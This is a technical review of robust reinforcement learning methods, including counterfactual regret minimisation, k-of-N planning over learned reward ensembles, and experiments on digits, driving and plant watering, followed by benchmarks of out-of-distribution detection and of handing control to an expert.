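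Unlike the standard rule, the pseudocode in the 2025 paper adds a round's regret to the total only if that regret is positive, so A's total could never fall after the second round. Mohammedalamen and colleagues state that their experiments used regret matching, and their convergence bound relies on the standard rule. Anyone who reimplements the method should probably follow the standard rule, not the pseudocode.

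### Decisions with later consequences

A guess about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, but in driving, the value of accelerating depends on what the car does afterwards, so the agent has to compare whole policies. With five actions and only 1,000 states, there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ policies that always take the same action in a given state, too many to keep a regret total for each.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) breaks this problem into smaller ones. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues developed it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) for games such as poker, where players can't see each other's cards. CFR keeps separate regret totals for each decision point, which groups together situations the player can't tell apart, such as all those with a particular hand after a particular sequence of bets. The regret for an action is how much more the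 player would have earned by taking it at that point, with the rest of their strategy unchanged.

CFR weights this regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that decision point. It leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, as if the player had been trying to reach that point, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". If CFR included that probability, a player whose current strategy never raises would accumulate no regret for the situations that follow a raise, and so would never learn to play them.

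Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole strategy is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each decision point. Regret matching at every point therefore drives the average regret of the whole strategy towards zero. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, if both players do this, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Zinkevich and colleagues used CFR on a simplified version of Texas hold'em with about 1.6 trillion game states, roughly 100 times as many as earlier methods handled.

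### Robust planning as a game

*Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) showed that it helps to plan against an imagined adversary even when the agent has no real opponent, as when a car plans for unfamiliar roads. In the paper's k-of-N game, chance draws N possible environments from the agent's belief, an adversary selects k of them, and chance picks one of the k at random. The agent must act without knowing which environment it is in. The adversary does best by selecting the k environments in which the policy earns least, so an equilibrium policy for the agent also has the best possible k-of-N value.

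A complete strategy for the adversary would have to include a plan for each of infinitely many possible draws. Chen and Bowling avoided this with a variant of CFR in which the adversary stores no strategy and, in each round, selects the k environments in which the current policy does worst. They updated the regrets using one of those k, chosen at random, whereas Mohammedalamen and colleagues average over all k.

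The objective was also new. An obvious way to be robust is to maximise the return that the policy reaches in, say, 90% of possible environments, but with general uncertainty this problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves it in every case. The k-of-N objective replaces the sharp cut-off with weights that decline gradually from the worst environments to the best. If η is an environment's rank for the policy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, its weight is proportional to

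1 − I_η(k, N − k)

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. For k = 1 this simplifies to (1 − η)^(N − 1). In 1-of-20, the worst draw comes from the worst 5% of the belief about 64% of the time, and from the worst 10% about 88% of the time. CVaR at 5% would put all its weight on the worst 5%. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), which later used k-of-N to choose small sets of tests for policies, notes that the rule approaches CVaR at the fraction k/N as N grows.

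The ratio k/N doesn't fully determine how cautious the agent will be. Chen and Bowling compared 1-of-5 with 10-of-50 on a simulated diabetes task, in which patients take insulin three times a day and respond to it differently. They evaluated the policies on more than 10,000 sampled environments. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst 20% of environments, but earned less return in the favourable ones. Both were more robust than a policy optimal for a single environment with average parameters.

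Chen and Bowling supplied the belief themselves. In the diabetes task, they wrote down the probability distributions, including how much patients vary. However, their algorithm only needs samples from the belief, and an ensemble can provide those. Mohammedalamen and colleagues replaced the supplied distribution with the learned ensemble. In their 2021 version, they note that other robust algorithms could potentially replace k-of-N CFR, so the learned belief is arguably the more important part of the method.

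### Why the networks agree about help

The agent chooses help in the shoe example because all four networks predict exactly 0.25 for it. They have never seen a shoe either, so this agreement needs an explanation. The 2021 version gives one, based on the last layer of each network. For each action, this layer calculates

predicted reward = w · h(x) + b

where h(x) is a list of features that the earlier layers extract from the picture x, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. For help, the right answer is 0.25 on every digit. A network can achieve this by setting all of w to zero and b to 0.25, and then it will predict 0.25 for a shoe too, whatever features the shoe has. The argument is that if training has any preference for small weights, every network in the ensemble will move towards this solution. For the guesses, the right answer varies with the picture, so the weights can't be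 zero and an unfamiliar picture can push the networks' predictions apart.

Training often includes an explicit penalty on large weights, but the image experiments set it to zero. The networks may still agree for a simpler reason. Their last layer receives only 15 features, and if those features vary independently of each other over 60,000 digits, only zero weights give 0.25 every time, with or without a penalty. The networks could still disagree on shoes if some feature were zero for every digit but active for shoes, because training would not determine its weight.

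A robust agent asks for help only because the networks' predictions differ for the guesses but not for help. Suppose the four networks instead predicted 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 and 0.0 for help. The average would still be 0.25, but at k = 2 the value of help would be 0, lower than that of either guess, so a smaller k would not lead the agent to ask for help. The algorithm cannot check whether the predictions differ in the right places. That depends on the training data and the networks' implicit prior.

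### A guarantee for tasks without an end

Chen and Bowling's analysis applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps, and their policies may depend on how many steps remain. Driving in the experiments has no fixed end. Mohammedalamen and colleagues extend the guarantee to such continuing tasks, with policies that depend only on the current state. With probability at least 1 − p, the best policy among those from the first T rounds has a k-of-N value within ε of the best possible, where

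ε = C / ((1 − γ)T) + 4U · √(2 log(1/p) / T)

and C = 2U · √(|A| · T)

U is the largest possible size of a reward, |A| is the number of actions, and C is the limit that regret matching puts on the total regret in any one state.

The proof depends on the performance difference lemma, a result from Kakade's 2003 thesis. Let v_s(π; r) be the return of policy π from state s under reward function r. The advantage ρ_s(a, π; r) is the amount gained by taking action a once in state s and then returning to π. For any rival policy π′,

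v_s(π′; r) − v_s(π; r) = E[ρ_S(A, π; r)] / (1 − γ)

where S is a state that the rival visits, with earlier visits counting more, and A is the rival's action there. For example, suppose that at every junction the rival's choice would be worth 0.01 more than the current driver's, even if the current driver took over again straight afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the rival's whole route is worth 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 more.

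The lemma lets us bound a whole policy's regret one state at a time. Regret matching keeps the total advantage of every action in every state below C over T rounds. Because the transitions never change, the rival's state-visit frequencies are the same in every round. Its total gain is therefore an average of those totals divided by 1 − γ, which is at most C / (1 − γ).

Two gaps remain between this and a statement about robustness. First, the k models in each round are the worst for the current policy, not for the rival. The rival's return would be the same or lower on its own worst models, so using the current policy's worst models can only favour the rival, and the bound still holds. Second, the algorithm uses random draws from the belief rather than the whole belief. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard inequality for sums of random errors, limits the error these draws are likely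 to introduce, which gives the second term of ε. Dividing everything by T gives the bound.

Since ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, enough rounds will bring the policy arbitrarily close to optimal, but the experiments used far too few for that. With rewards between −1 and 1, 11 actions, γ = 0, 100 rounds and p = 0.05, the first term is 0.66 and the second 0.98, so ε is about 1.64. The values of two policies can differ by at most 2, so the guarantee is almost empty. In the actual digit task, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the values can differ by at most 1, which is less than ε, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

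Reducing ε to 0.1 would take about 27,000 rounds. At 20 new networks per round, that is 540,000 networks, or around 13,500 GPU hours at the rate of the original experiments. For the driving task, with five actions and γ = 0.99, the bound after 100 rounds is about 46U, but no two policies can differ by more than 2U.

The evidence that 100 rounds are enough is therefore empirical. Mohammedalamen and colleagues plot the policy's return in each round and find that it levels off fairly quickly and varies little between runs. This is reassuring, but a return can level off below the best possible value. The regret totals that the algorithm already stores would give a tighter bound on this gap than the worst-case formula. The repeated runs also use the same 2,000 networks in a different order, so their similarity doesn't show that a newly trained ensemble would lead to the same behaviour.

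The experiments also use the policy from the last round, while the theorem covers the best policy or, with a weaker bound, one picked at random. Chen and Bowling make a similar substitution, arguing that people stop a computation when it suits them, which is random enough in practice. In the shoe example, the policy changes sharply between rounds early on, so the choice of round could matter if a run is short.

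Even a tight bound would guarantee only that the policy is nearly the best for the k-of-N objective under the agent's belief, which is the ensemble's distribution. If every network were wrong about shoes in the same way, the guarantee would still hold, but the agent would guess.

### Known transitions and small tables

The policy is a table with a row for each state and a regret total for each action. This works for a small grid, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues deliberately kept their driving task small by limiting how far the driver can see and how many obstacles can appear. A real car's camera would rarely produce the same image twice, so the policy would need a network instead of a table. Other researchers have combined CFR with such approximations, but the proof would then have to account for the approximation errors.

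To find the k worst models, the algorithm also needs the policy's exact return under each of the N reward functions in every round. In the driving task, the program computes these returns by repeatedly updating the value of every state and action until none changes by more than a millionth. 100 rounds take about three minutes, while training the ensemble takes roughly 25 minutes per network, or 833 CPU hours in total. In a larger environment, computing returns could take a larger share of the time, and the algorithm would probably have to estimate them. With poor estimates, it might pick the wrong models as the worst.

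The most restrictive assumption is that the agent knows the transitions, even in the unfamiliar environment. If the transitions were uncertain, the rival in the proof would visit different states under different models, and its gain would no longer be an average of the same regret totals.

The policy would also have to be more complicated. When only the rewards are uncertain, and the agent doesn't see them while acting, it can't learn from its observations which reward function is right, so it loses nothing by ignoring the past. But if the transitions are uncertain, the past contains useful information. If a car has just skidded on one corner, the next is probably slippery too, so the best action depends on what has happened as well as on where the car is.

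A policy that depends on the whole history grows exponentially with the number of steps. Chen and Bowling's diabetes task has nine states, three actions and three steps. If only the rewards are uncertain, a policy needs 27 decisions, one for each state at each step. If the transitions are uncertain, the policy must take account of the whole history, and their formula gives 6,813 decision points. With ten steps, the numbers would be 90 and about 71 trillion. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, also attributes this growth to the policy's dependence on history.

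Other objectives share this difficulty with k-of-N. In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) proved that the objectives they studied, which balance average performance against the bad cases, are NP-hard to optimise, so they developed approximate algorithms. Chen and Bowling's efficient method extends to many objectives that give more weight to worse cases, but only if the uncertainty is confined to rewards or the task has a short, fixed length. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write that a sound algorithm for uncertain transitions "appears" to need policies that depend on the whole history, and suggest that a weaker notion of regret might avoid this.

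## Small experiments with unfamiliar images, roads and plants

In the digit tasks, the agent's actions do not affect which picture comes next, so the difficulty with uncertain transitions does not arise. After training their networks on digits alone, Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested the agent on 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 handwritten letters. They compared four settings of k-of-N. The most cautious was 1-of-20, followed by 1-of-10 and 5-of-10, while 10-of-10 averages all the networks drawn. Their baseline was an ordinary agent with a single network.

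### Asking for help with shoes and letters

When the agent planned for one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters, compared with about 2% and 1% for the baseline. When the agent planned for all the pictures in a set together, the 1-of-20 policy's rates fell to 29% for clothing and 6% for letters. A deployed system usually encounters one unfamiliar input at a time, so the higher rates are probably more relevant, though the agent must then compute a new policy for each picture.

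Risk aversion should not be necessary in this task. An agent with no idea what a letter means could give each of the ten guesses a one-in-ten chance of being right, which makes a guess worth 0.1. Help is worth 0.25, so an agent maximizing average reward would ask for it. But the 10-of-10 policy asked for help with only about 3% of letters when it planned for all of them together. For most letters, the networks' average prediction for at least one digit must therefore have been above 0.25. So in this task the k-of-N rule also compensates for networks that are too confident on average.

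The paper contradicts itself about letters that look like digits. According to the main text, when the 1-of-20 policy doesn't ask for help, it is because the letter resembles a digit, as O, S, I, L, J and Z do. A passage in the appendix says these letters lead to more requests for help because they are ambiguous. The published chart of actions for each letter supports the main text, except that J doesn't belong in its list. With one picture at a time, the policy asked for help with about 90% of Es, Fs and Js, but with 30% of Ls and Zs, 20% of Is, 10% of Ss and almost no Os.

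The agent therefore treats an O as a familiar zero. Black ice poses the same problem on the road because it is dangerous but looks like ordinary wet tarmac. Networks that judge a road by its appearance may all agree that it is safe.

Caution did little harm to performance on familiar digits in this task. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues had the agent plan for all the test digits together, it labelled more than 99.3% of them correctly in every setting and almost never asked for help. With one digit at a time, the 1-of-20 policy labelled 96.87% correctly and asked for help with 2.83%. The main text gives this help rate as below 2%, but the detailed results list 2.83%. The 10-of-10 policy labelled 99.39% correctly and asked for help with 0.02%.

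The cautious policy made about half as many mistakes as the 10-of-10 policy (0.30% against 0.59%), but it asked for help nearly ten more times for each mistake it avoided. Its average reward was about 0.976, compared with 0.994 for the 10-of-10 policy. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad a mistake is, and in this task a wrong guess earns nothing, only 0.25 less than asking for help.

### When the cautious action is less obvious

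An agent could also solve the first task with a simple rule of choosing action eleven whenever a picture is unfamiliar. To prevent this, Mohammedalamen and colleagues removed action eleven and changed the rewards. Guessing the digit a now earns a + 1 if right and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong. A guess of zero earns 1 or loses about 0.22, while a guess of nine earns 10 or loses about 1.22.

If all ten digits are equally likely, every guess has the same average reward:

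(1/10)(a + 1) − (9/10)(a + 2)/9 = −1/10

No guess is better than another on average, but a low guess loses less if it is wrong. Guessing low is therefore the cautious choice, and the agent has to work this out from the rewards. A detector for unfamiliar pictures would not be enough, because the agent would still have to work out what to do next.

On images of clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies chose lower digits on average than the non-robust policies, and 5-of-10 was in between. The order was the same for letters, but the differences were small when the agent planned for all the letters together.

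Another version again lets the agent ask for help, but help is available only some of the time, and an extra input tells the agent when it is. If help is available, asking earns 0.05, which is better than any wrong guess and worse than any right one. If not, asking loses 1.22, as much as the worst wrong guess. A fixed rule of asking for help when unsure would therefore do badly whenever help was unavailable. When help was available, the robust policies asked for it with unfamiliar pictures much more often than the other policies did. When it was unavailable, the robust policies never asked and guessed low instead.

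Caution was much more expensive in this version, even on familiar digits. With one digit at a time and help available, the 1-of-20 policy labelled only 84.13% correctly and asked for help with 10.42%, so about 5.5% of its answers were wrong. Without help, 11.5% were wrong. The 10-of-10 policy got about 0.7% wrong in both cases. (It is a safer comparison than the single-network baseline, for which the paper lists identical figures in two different experiments, probably because of a copying error.)

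In the first task, caution replaced mistakes with requests for help, but here it added mistakes, probably because the agent guards against the worst of 20 networks. If that network misreads a nine, guessing nine seems likely to lose 1.22, and a low guess limits the loss, even though the other 19 networks read the digit correctly.

### What makes the agent more or less cautious

Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first task with 1%, 10% and 100% of the training digits (600, 6,000 and 60,000 pictures). Before doing so, they added a little random noise to the rewards so that a network would need several examples to learn that asking for help always has the same expected reward.

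With 1% of the data, the paper reports that greater robustness had no effect on caution, although its charts suggest some effect remained when the agent planned for one picture at a time. On the letters A to E, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help 20–30% of the time, while single networks asked about 10% of the time. With the full training set, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 60–90% of the same letters.

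The agent was more cautious after training on 10% of the data than after training on any other amount, including all of it. A plausible explanation is that 6,000 examples are enough for the networks to agree about asking for help but not about the guesses. The extra caution also affected familiar pictures. With one digit at a time, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 9.08% of familiar digits after training on 10% of the data, but only 2.47% after training on all of it. Frequent requests for help with strange pictures can therefore mean that the agent has not learned the familiar ones properly.

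The reward for help matters just as much. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues raised it to 0.5, the cautious policies asked for help with almost all unfamiliar pictures, and when they lowered it to 0.1, they asked less often. The results for the 1-of-20 policy on familiar digits, one at a time, were:

| Reward for help | Correct | Asked for help | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.83% | 0.00% | 1.17% |
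| 0.25 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 92.37% | 7.63% | 0.00% |

At a reward of 0.1, the cautious policy never asked for help with a familiar digit, and it made more mistakes than the 10-of-10 policy, which got about 0.6% wrong. The 89% for clothing therefore depends partly on the experimenters' choice of 0.25. The order of the settings from more to less cautious stayed the same at all three rewards, which is better evidence for the method than any single percentage.

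### Obstacles that move onto the road

The driving task tests whether caution works when one decision affects the next. A small image shows a two-lane road with a ditch on either side. The car sees two squares ahead and can travel up to three squares per step, so at top speed it travels farther than it can see. The agent gains 1 point for each square forward, loses 2 for each square of ditch, and loses twice the car's speed for driving over an obstacle. It can accelerate, brake, keep going or change lane in either direction.

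In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, but in the test they can also appear on the road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues used N = 20 with six values of k and ran each setting five times. The non-robust policies drove at full speed almost all the time in the test, as they had learned to in training. The more robust policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds.

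The networks had no data about obstacles on the road, so this caution must come from how they extrapolated. Each network receives the image as four separate layers, which mark the pavement, the ditch, the car and the obstacles. During training, every crash happened in a ditch. A network can therefore fit the training data perfectly by linking the penalty either to the car being on an obstacle or to the car being on an obstacle in a ditch. Which link it learns can depend on its random starting weights. Only a network that learns the first link predicts a penalty for hitting an obstacle on the road.

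Suppose that 30% of the networks carry the penalty over. At speed v, driving over an obstacle on the road earns v according to a network without the penalty, and v − 2v = −v according to one with it. The average is

0.7v − 0.3v = 0.4v

which rises with speed, so an agent that averages the networks has no reason to slow down. An agent that draws 20 networks will have at least one with the penalty 99.9% of the time. According to that network, hitting an obstacle at speed 3 loses 3, and hitting it at speed 1 loses only 1. The 1-of-20 policy plans for whichever network gives it the lowest return, so it has good reason to slow down or steer around.

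The agent learned this from crashes in the ditch. Its training data include every possible transition in the familiar world and its reward, so they cover every way of hitting an obstacle there. A real car would have to collect such examples by crashing, or its designers would have to simulate them. If the ditches had contained no obstacles in training, the networks would have had no collision penalty to carry over. They might still have disagreed about obstacles, but for reasons unrelated to crashes.

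The slow driving also depends on how the designers wrote the penalty. If every collision had carried a fixed penalty of 2, driving over an obstacle at speed 3 would have given a net reward of 1, compared with −1 at speed 1. A car about to crash would then have received more reward by crashing fast, although slowing down would still have given it more time to change lane.

### Plants, cacti and hidden rewards

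The digit and driving agents see every reward in training and none afterwards. A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) covers the cases in between, where the agent sees only some of its rewards. It adds a monitor to the ordinary environment that controls whether the agent sees each reward. Hidden rewards still count towards the agent's return. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves while the task stays the same. Its agents assume the worst about rewards they can never see. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to see its rewards, but pressing it carries a penalty, and the agent does best to walk to its goal without pressing it.

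If the agent can never see the rewards in some states, exploring more won't show it which policy is best there. It has to generalise from the rewards it can see, and it may do so wrongly. One such error is overgeneralisation, which means confidently extending a learned reward to situations where it does not hold.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) studied this with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room of 10 by 10 squares. Watering a dry plant earns 1, watering a wet one loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. The robot sees its rewards only in the left half of the room. A reward model trained on those rewards predicts the missing ones in the right half.

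When both halves contained the same kind of plant, the robot watered the plants properly in both. To measure how well the reward model generalised, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in the journal version of *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use a ratio:

overgeneralisation = mean squared error where rewards are hidden / mean squared error where rewards are visible

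In this room the ratio was 1.004, so the predictions were about as accurate on the right as on the left.

They then added four cacti to the right half only. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, which the robot never observes. The robot's input distinguishes the two, encoding an ordinary plant as [1, 1, 0] and a cactus as [0, 1, 1], but it still watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

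The overgeneralisation ratio rose to over two billion. The exact number means little, because the ratio divides by the error in the left half, which had almost vanished. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report a margin of error more than 30,000 times the ratio itself. Calculating the ratio also requires the hidden rewards, so the experimenters can use it but the robot can't. Disagreement between the members of an ensemble could be useful to the robot because calculating it doesn't require those rewards.

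Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested caution in a different room, which they call the botanical garden. Cacti grow in both halves of this room, so the robot learns that watering them is bad. The right half also contains four plants of new kinds. The experiment therefore shows how a cautious robot treats new plants once it knows about cacti, but not whether caution would have saved the cacti in the earlier room.

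They trained 500 reward models on the left half. Even the simplest version of the room has about 4.4 × 10²¹ states, far too many for the original algorithm's table of regrets. Their pseudocode instead draws ten reward models at a time, averages the k lowest reward predictions, and repeats this 50 times. It then uses the overall average as the reward to train an ordinary network that chooses the robot's actions. This makes the method practical for larger environments, but the original algorithm's convergence proof does not cover this version.

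The average number of times the robot watered each kind of plant per episode, over 30 runs, was:

| Plant | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New, [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New, [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
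| New, [0, 0, 1] or [1, 0, 1] | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the main result, the most cautious policy watered the plant [1, 0, 0] about a fifth as often as the robot with one reward model. However, that robot's baseline of 4.01 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Caution would have reduced watering by only 7% if the true baseline were 0.81, and by 91% if it were 8.02. The published interval for the ratio, 0.19 to 0.20, is far too narrow to reflect this uncertainty.

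Most of the reduction also came from averaging rather than caution. The 10-of-10 policy, which gives no extra weight to bad cases, watered this plant only 1.23 times per episode, accounting for about 85% of the drop from 4.01 to 0.75. Single reward models probably differ a lot on this plant, and averaging evens out the differences. Caution then reduced watering by a further 39%. This smaller effect is much more certain, because the intervals for the two policies, 1.10 to 1.37 and 0.69 to 0.80, are narrow and do not overlap.

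Caution also reduced the watering of ordinary plants. In the right half, the 1-of-10 policy watered them 12% less often than the 10-of-10 policy, though 16% more often than the baseline with one reward model. The comparison with the 10-of-10 policy is more useful because a designer who can use the ensemble could choose either policy.

The plants' codes largely explain which new plants the robot watered. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that [1, 0, 0] looks like a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model predicts the reward for watering by starting from the floor's −0.2 and adding a weight for each 1 in the code. The smallest weights that give 1 for a dry plant and −1 for a cactus are about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93. With these weights, the model predicts 0.87 for [1, 0, 0], −1.13 for [0, 0, 1] and values close to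 zero for the other three new plants. The actual networks are more complicated, but the robot's watering follows the same order.

With different codes, the same method might have watered other plants or none. It is also unclear whether leaving the new plants dry is right, because a robot that cautiously avoids watering an unfamiliar fern may let it die.

### The cost of large ensembles

Training networks took almost all the computing time in these experiments. Training 2,000 digit networks took about 50 GPU-hours, or 90 seconds each, and all the digit experiments together took about 300 GPU-hours. In the driving task, planning for all six values of k added less than two hours to the training time. Training the 500 reward models for the botanical garden took 83.3 hours on a fifth of a modern GPU, and the k-of-N calculation took under 15 seconds.

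A designer can try several levels of caution without training new reward models, because the same networks work for every value of k. However, the compute needed for the ensemble grows with the compute needed for each network. If one reward model took a day to train, 2,000 of them would take about five and a half years on one GPU. The robot experiments that use disagreement about collisions or dynamics use far fewer networks, such as the seven in Dyna-SAuR. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest looking into methods that need less compute, including single networks built to represent their own uncertainty.

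### What designers still supply

None of these agents had a list of dangers or a designated safe action, but their designers made several choices that affected how cautious the agents were.

The designers still have to choose k and N. In the driving task, k controls how slowly the car goes, and the right speed depends on how bad a crash would be compared with arriving late. They can't find the best k by measuring reward in the novel situation, because none is available there, so they have to pick a value in advance using what they know about the task.

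In the two digit-guessing tasks with larger rewards for higher digits, Mohammedalamen and colleagues used a training objective that gave the networks' errors on a guess of nine a hundredth of the weight of errors on a guess of zero. This stops the large rewards from dominating the training, but it also tolerates errors ten times as large on a guess of nine. The networks can then disagree more about high guesses, which probably helps push the cautious agent towards low ones.

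The input encoding also affects what the agent can carry over to new situations. The driving networks' input has a separate layer for obstacles, which makes it easy to recognise the same obstacle on the road and in the ditch. A camera image has no such layer, so a network would have to learn what an obstacle is before it could carry over any penalty.

The agent also needs a reasonably harmless option, which in the experiments was asking for help, guessing low, driving slowly or leaving a plant alone. A robust agent can choose the least bad action it knows of, but that action will still be dangerous if all the available actions are.

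Finally, the training data must contain something to generalise from. For the driver this was the penalty for crashes in the ditch, and for the digit agent it was the constant reward for help. The second case depends on the same kind of extrapolation that killed the cacti. The digit agent had only asked for help with digits, but its networks predicted that help would be just as valuable with a shoe. If the helper only knew about digits, asking about shoes could be useless, and the networks would still agree on the value of help, so their agreement would not reveal the problem.

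These requirements are more general than a rule about snow or cacti, and designers can meet some of them without knowing what the danger will be. However, neither study compares its method with one that is given safety information, so neither measures how much work learned caution saves or how much performance it sacrifices. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that marking action eleven as safe would be easy and effective in their first task. In the driving task, a designer who thought of obstacles on the road could add a penalty for them in one line, without training 2,000 networks. A fair test would also have to include hazards the designer did not think of, and count the time spent writing rules as well as training.

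## Does learned uncertainty rise in unfamiliar situations?

Learned caution works only if measured uncertainty is high where the agent is wrong and low where it is right. For example, a car that slows down when its networks' predictions differ will not slow down on snow if those predictions are all equally optimistic, and it will crawl everywhere if they differ even on dry roads. Researchers can test the uncertainty measure separately from the policy by putting a trained agent in altered conditions and checking whether its uncertainty score rises.

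### Scores, false alarms and delays

A detector scores each step, and higher scores should mean less familiar conditions. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three abnormal steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The abnormal step scores higher in eight of the nine abnormal-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

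A deployed agent also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. In this example, the threshold must be 0.4 or lower to catch all three abnormal steps, but at 0.4 one of the three normal steps also raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps that raise an alarm, and researchers often report it at the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm.

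In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured all three for eight detectors. Their agent had learned to land a simulated lunar module using eight readings, such as position, speed and tilt. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. Some faults corrupted the sensor readings, for example with noise. Others changed the flight itself, for example when an engine command stuck. Every fault began at step 166 of 500, which left 334 steps to detect it.

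Scores can drift during a flight even if nothing goes wrong. In fault-free flights, a late step had a higher ensemble disagreement than an early one about 67% of the time. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty step with the same time step in a fault-free flight. The averages over the nine faults were:

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
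| Probabilistic dynamics ensemble | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the networks' predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
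| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar flights move apart | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Build-up of small deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

Ensemble disagreement was a mediocre detector. At the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps, it raised alarms on 64% of normal ones, compared with about 95% for random guessing. This false-alarm rate ranged from 6% to 94% depending on the fault. The delay of 132 steps comes from a different threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set using normal data alone, so the 64% rate may not apply there.

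The probabilistic dynamics ensemble also consists of networks that predict the next state, but it computes its score after that state is observed. The score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest of the networks' sampled predictions. This detector was the best at distinguishing faults from normal behavior, but it raised alarms late because its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal data. When a fault exaggerated all the lander's movements, it had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps.

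A planner cannot use prediction error to choose an action, because it has to compare actions before their results are known. It can calculate disagreement in advance, but disagreement depends only on the current state and the proposed action. If the physics changes while the state still looks familiar, disagreement stays low until the altered movement takes the lander into an unusual state. Disagreement would also stay low at first for the car on black ice.

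Nearly every detector missed two faults. In one, the recorded observations were up to ten steps out of date, so each looked normal by itself. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.697 and a false-alarm rate of 85%. In the other, the lander's movements were exaggerated only when it fired its main engine. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.636 and never raised an alarm before the end of the flight. Small faults were also hard to detect. The dynamics ensemble had an AUROC of only 0.608 when all movements were 15% too large.

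These results come from one simple environment and one trained policy, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But other evidence also suggests that detectors should look at several steps together. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) note that most tests add fresh noise at every step, whereas dust on a camera lens distorts a whole series of readings in the same way. When they added noise that partly carried over from earlier steps, leading detectors missed it, but their own detector, which extracts time-series features, found it reliably.

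### Handing control to an expert

A good uncertainty score is useful only if it improves decisions, such as when to ask for help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) introduce YRC-Bench, in which an agent decides at every step whether to act or hand control to an expert. The agent first masters a set of tasks without an expert, then faces changed versions, such as a larger maze or a robot arm with objects of new shapes and colours. The 19 environments are three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot tasks. The experts are programs that do well on the changed versions.

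Each step under the expert's control has a price:

r = R − α · R̄

R is the ordinary reward and R̄ is the expert's average reward per step. With α near 0, getting help barely reduces the agent's reward. At α = 1, an agent that always hands control to the expert earns about zero in total. Danesh and colleagues combine the results for several values of α into one score.

They compared 23 methods and trained or tuned more than 2,600 policies. Several methods hand over when the confidence of the agent's own network, such as the probability it gives to its preferred action, falls below a threshold. Another, Deep SVDD, learns to map normal observations into a small sphere and flags any observation that lands outside it. The simplest methods always hand over, never hand over, or do so at random.

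No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Handing control to the expert at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. To estimate the best achievable result, Danesh and colleagues also trained "oracle" policies with access to the expert and the changed tasks, which the other methods lacked. The oracles did substantially better in 10 environments. On the robot box-packing task, the weakest oracle scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method 0.73. On the other four robot tasks, the oracles were at least 21% ahead. Ordinary methods came close to the oracles in only three environments, including a grid puzzle with deadly lava.

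Choosing thresholds with knowledge of the changed tasks made little difference in most environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on one score is too simple. The score may also contain too little information. In 15 environments, oracles that saw the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal signals. This suggests that an agent trained only to act does not develop uncertainty signals that are easy to extract.

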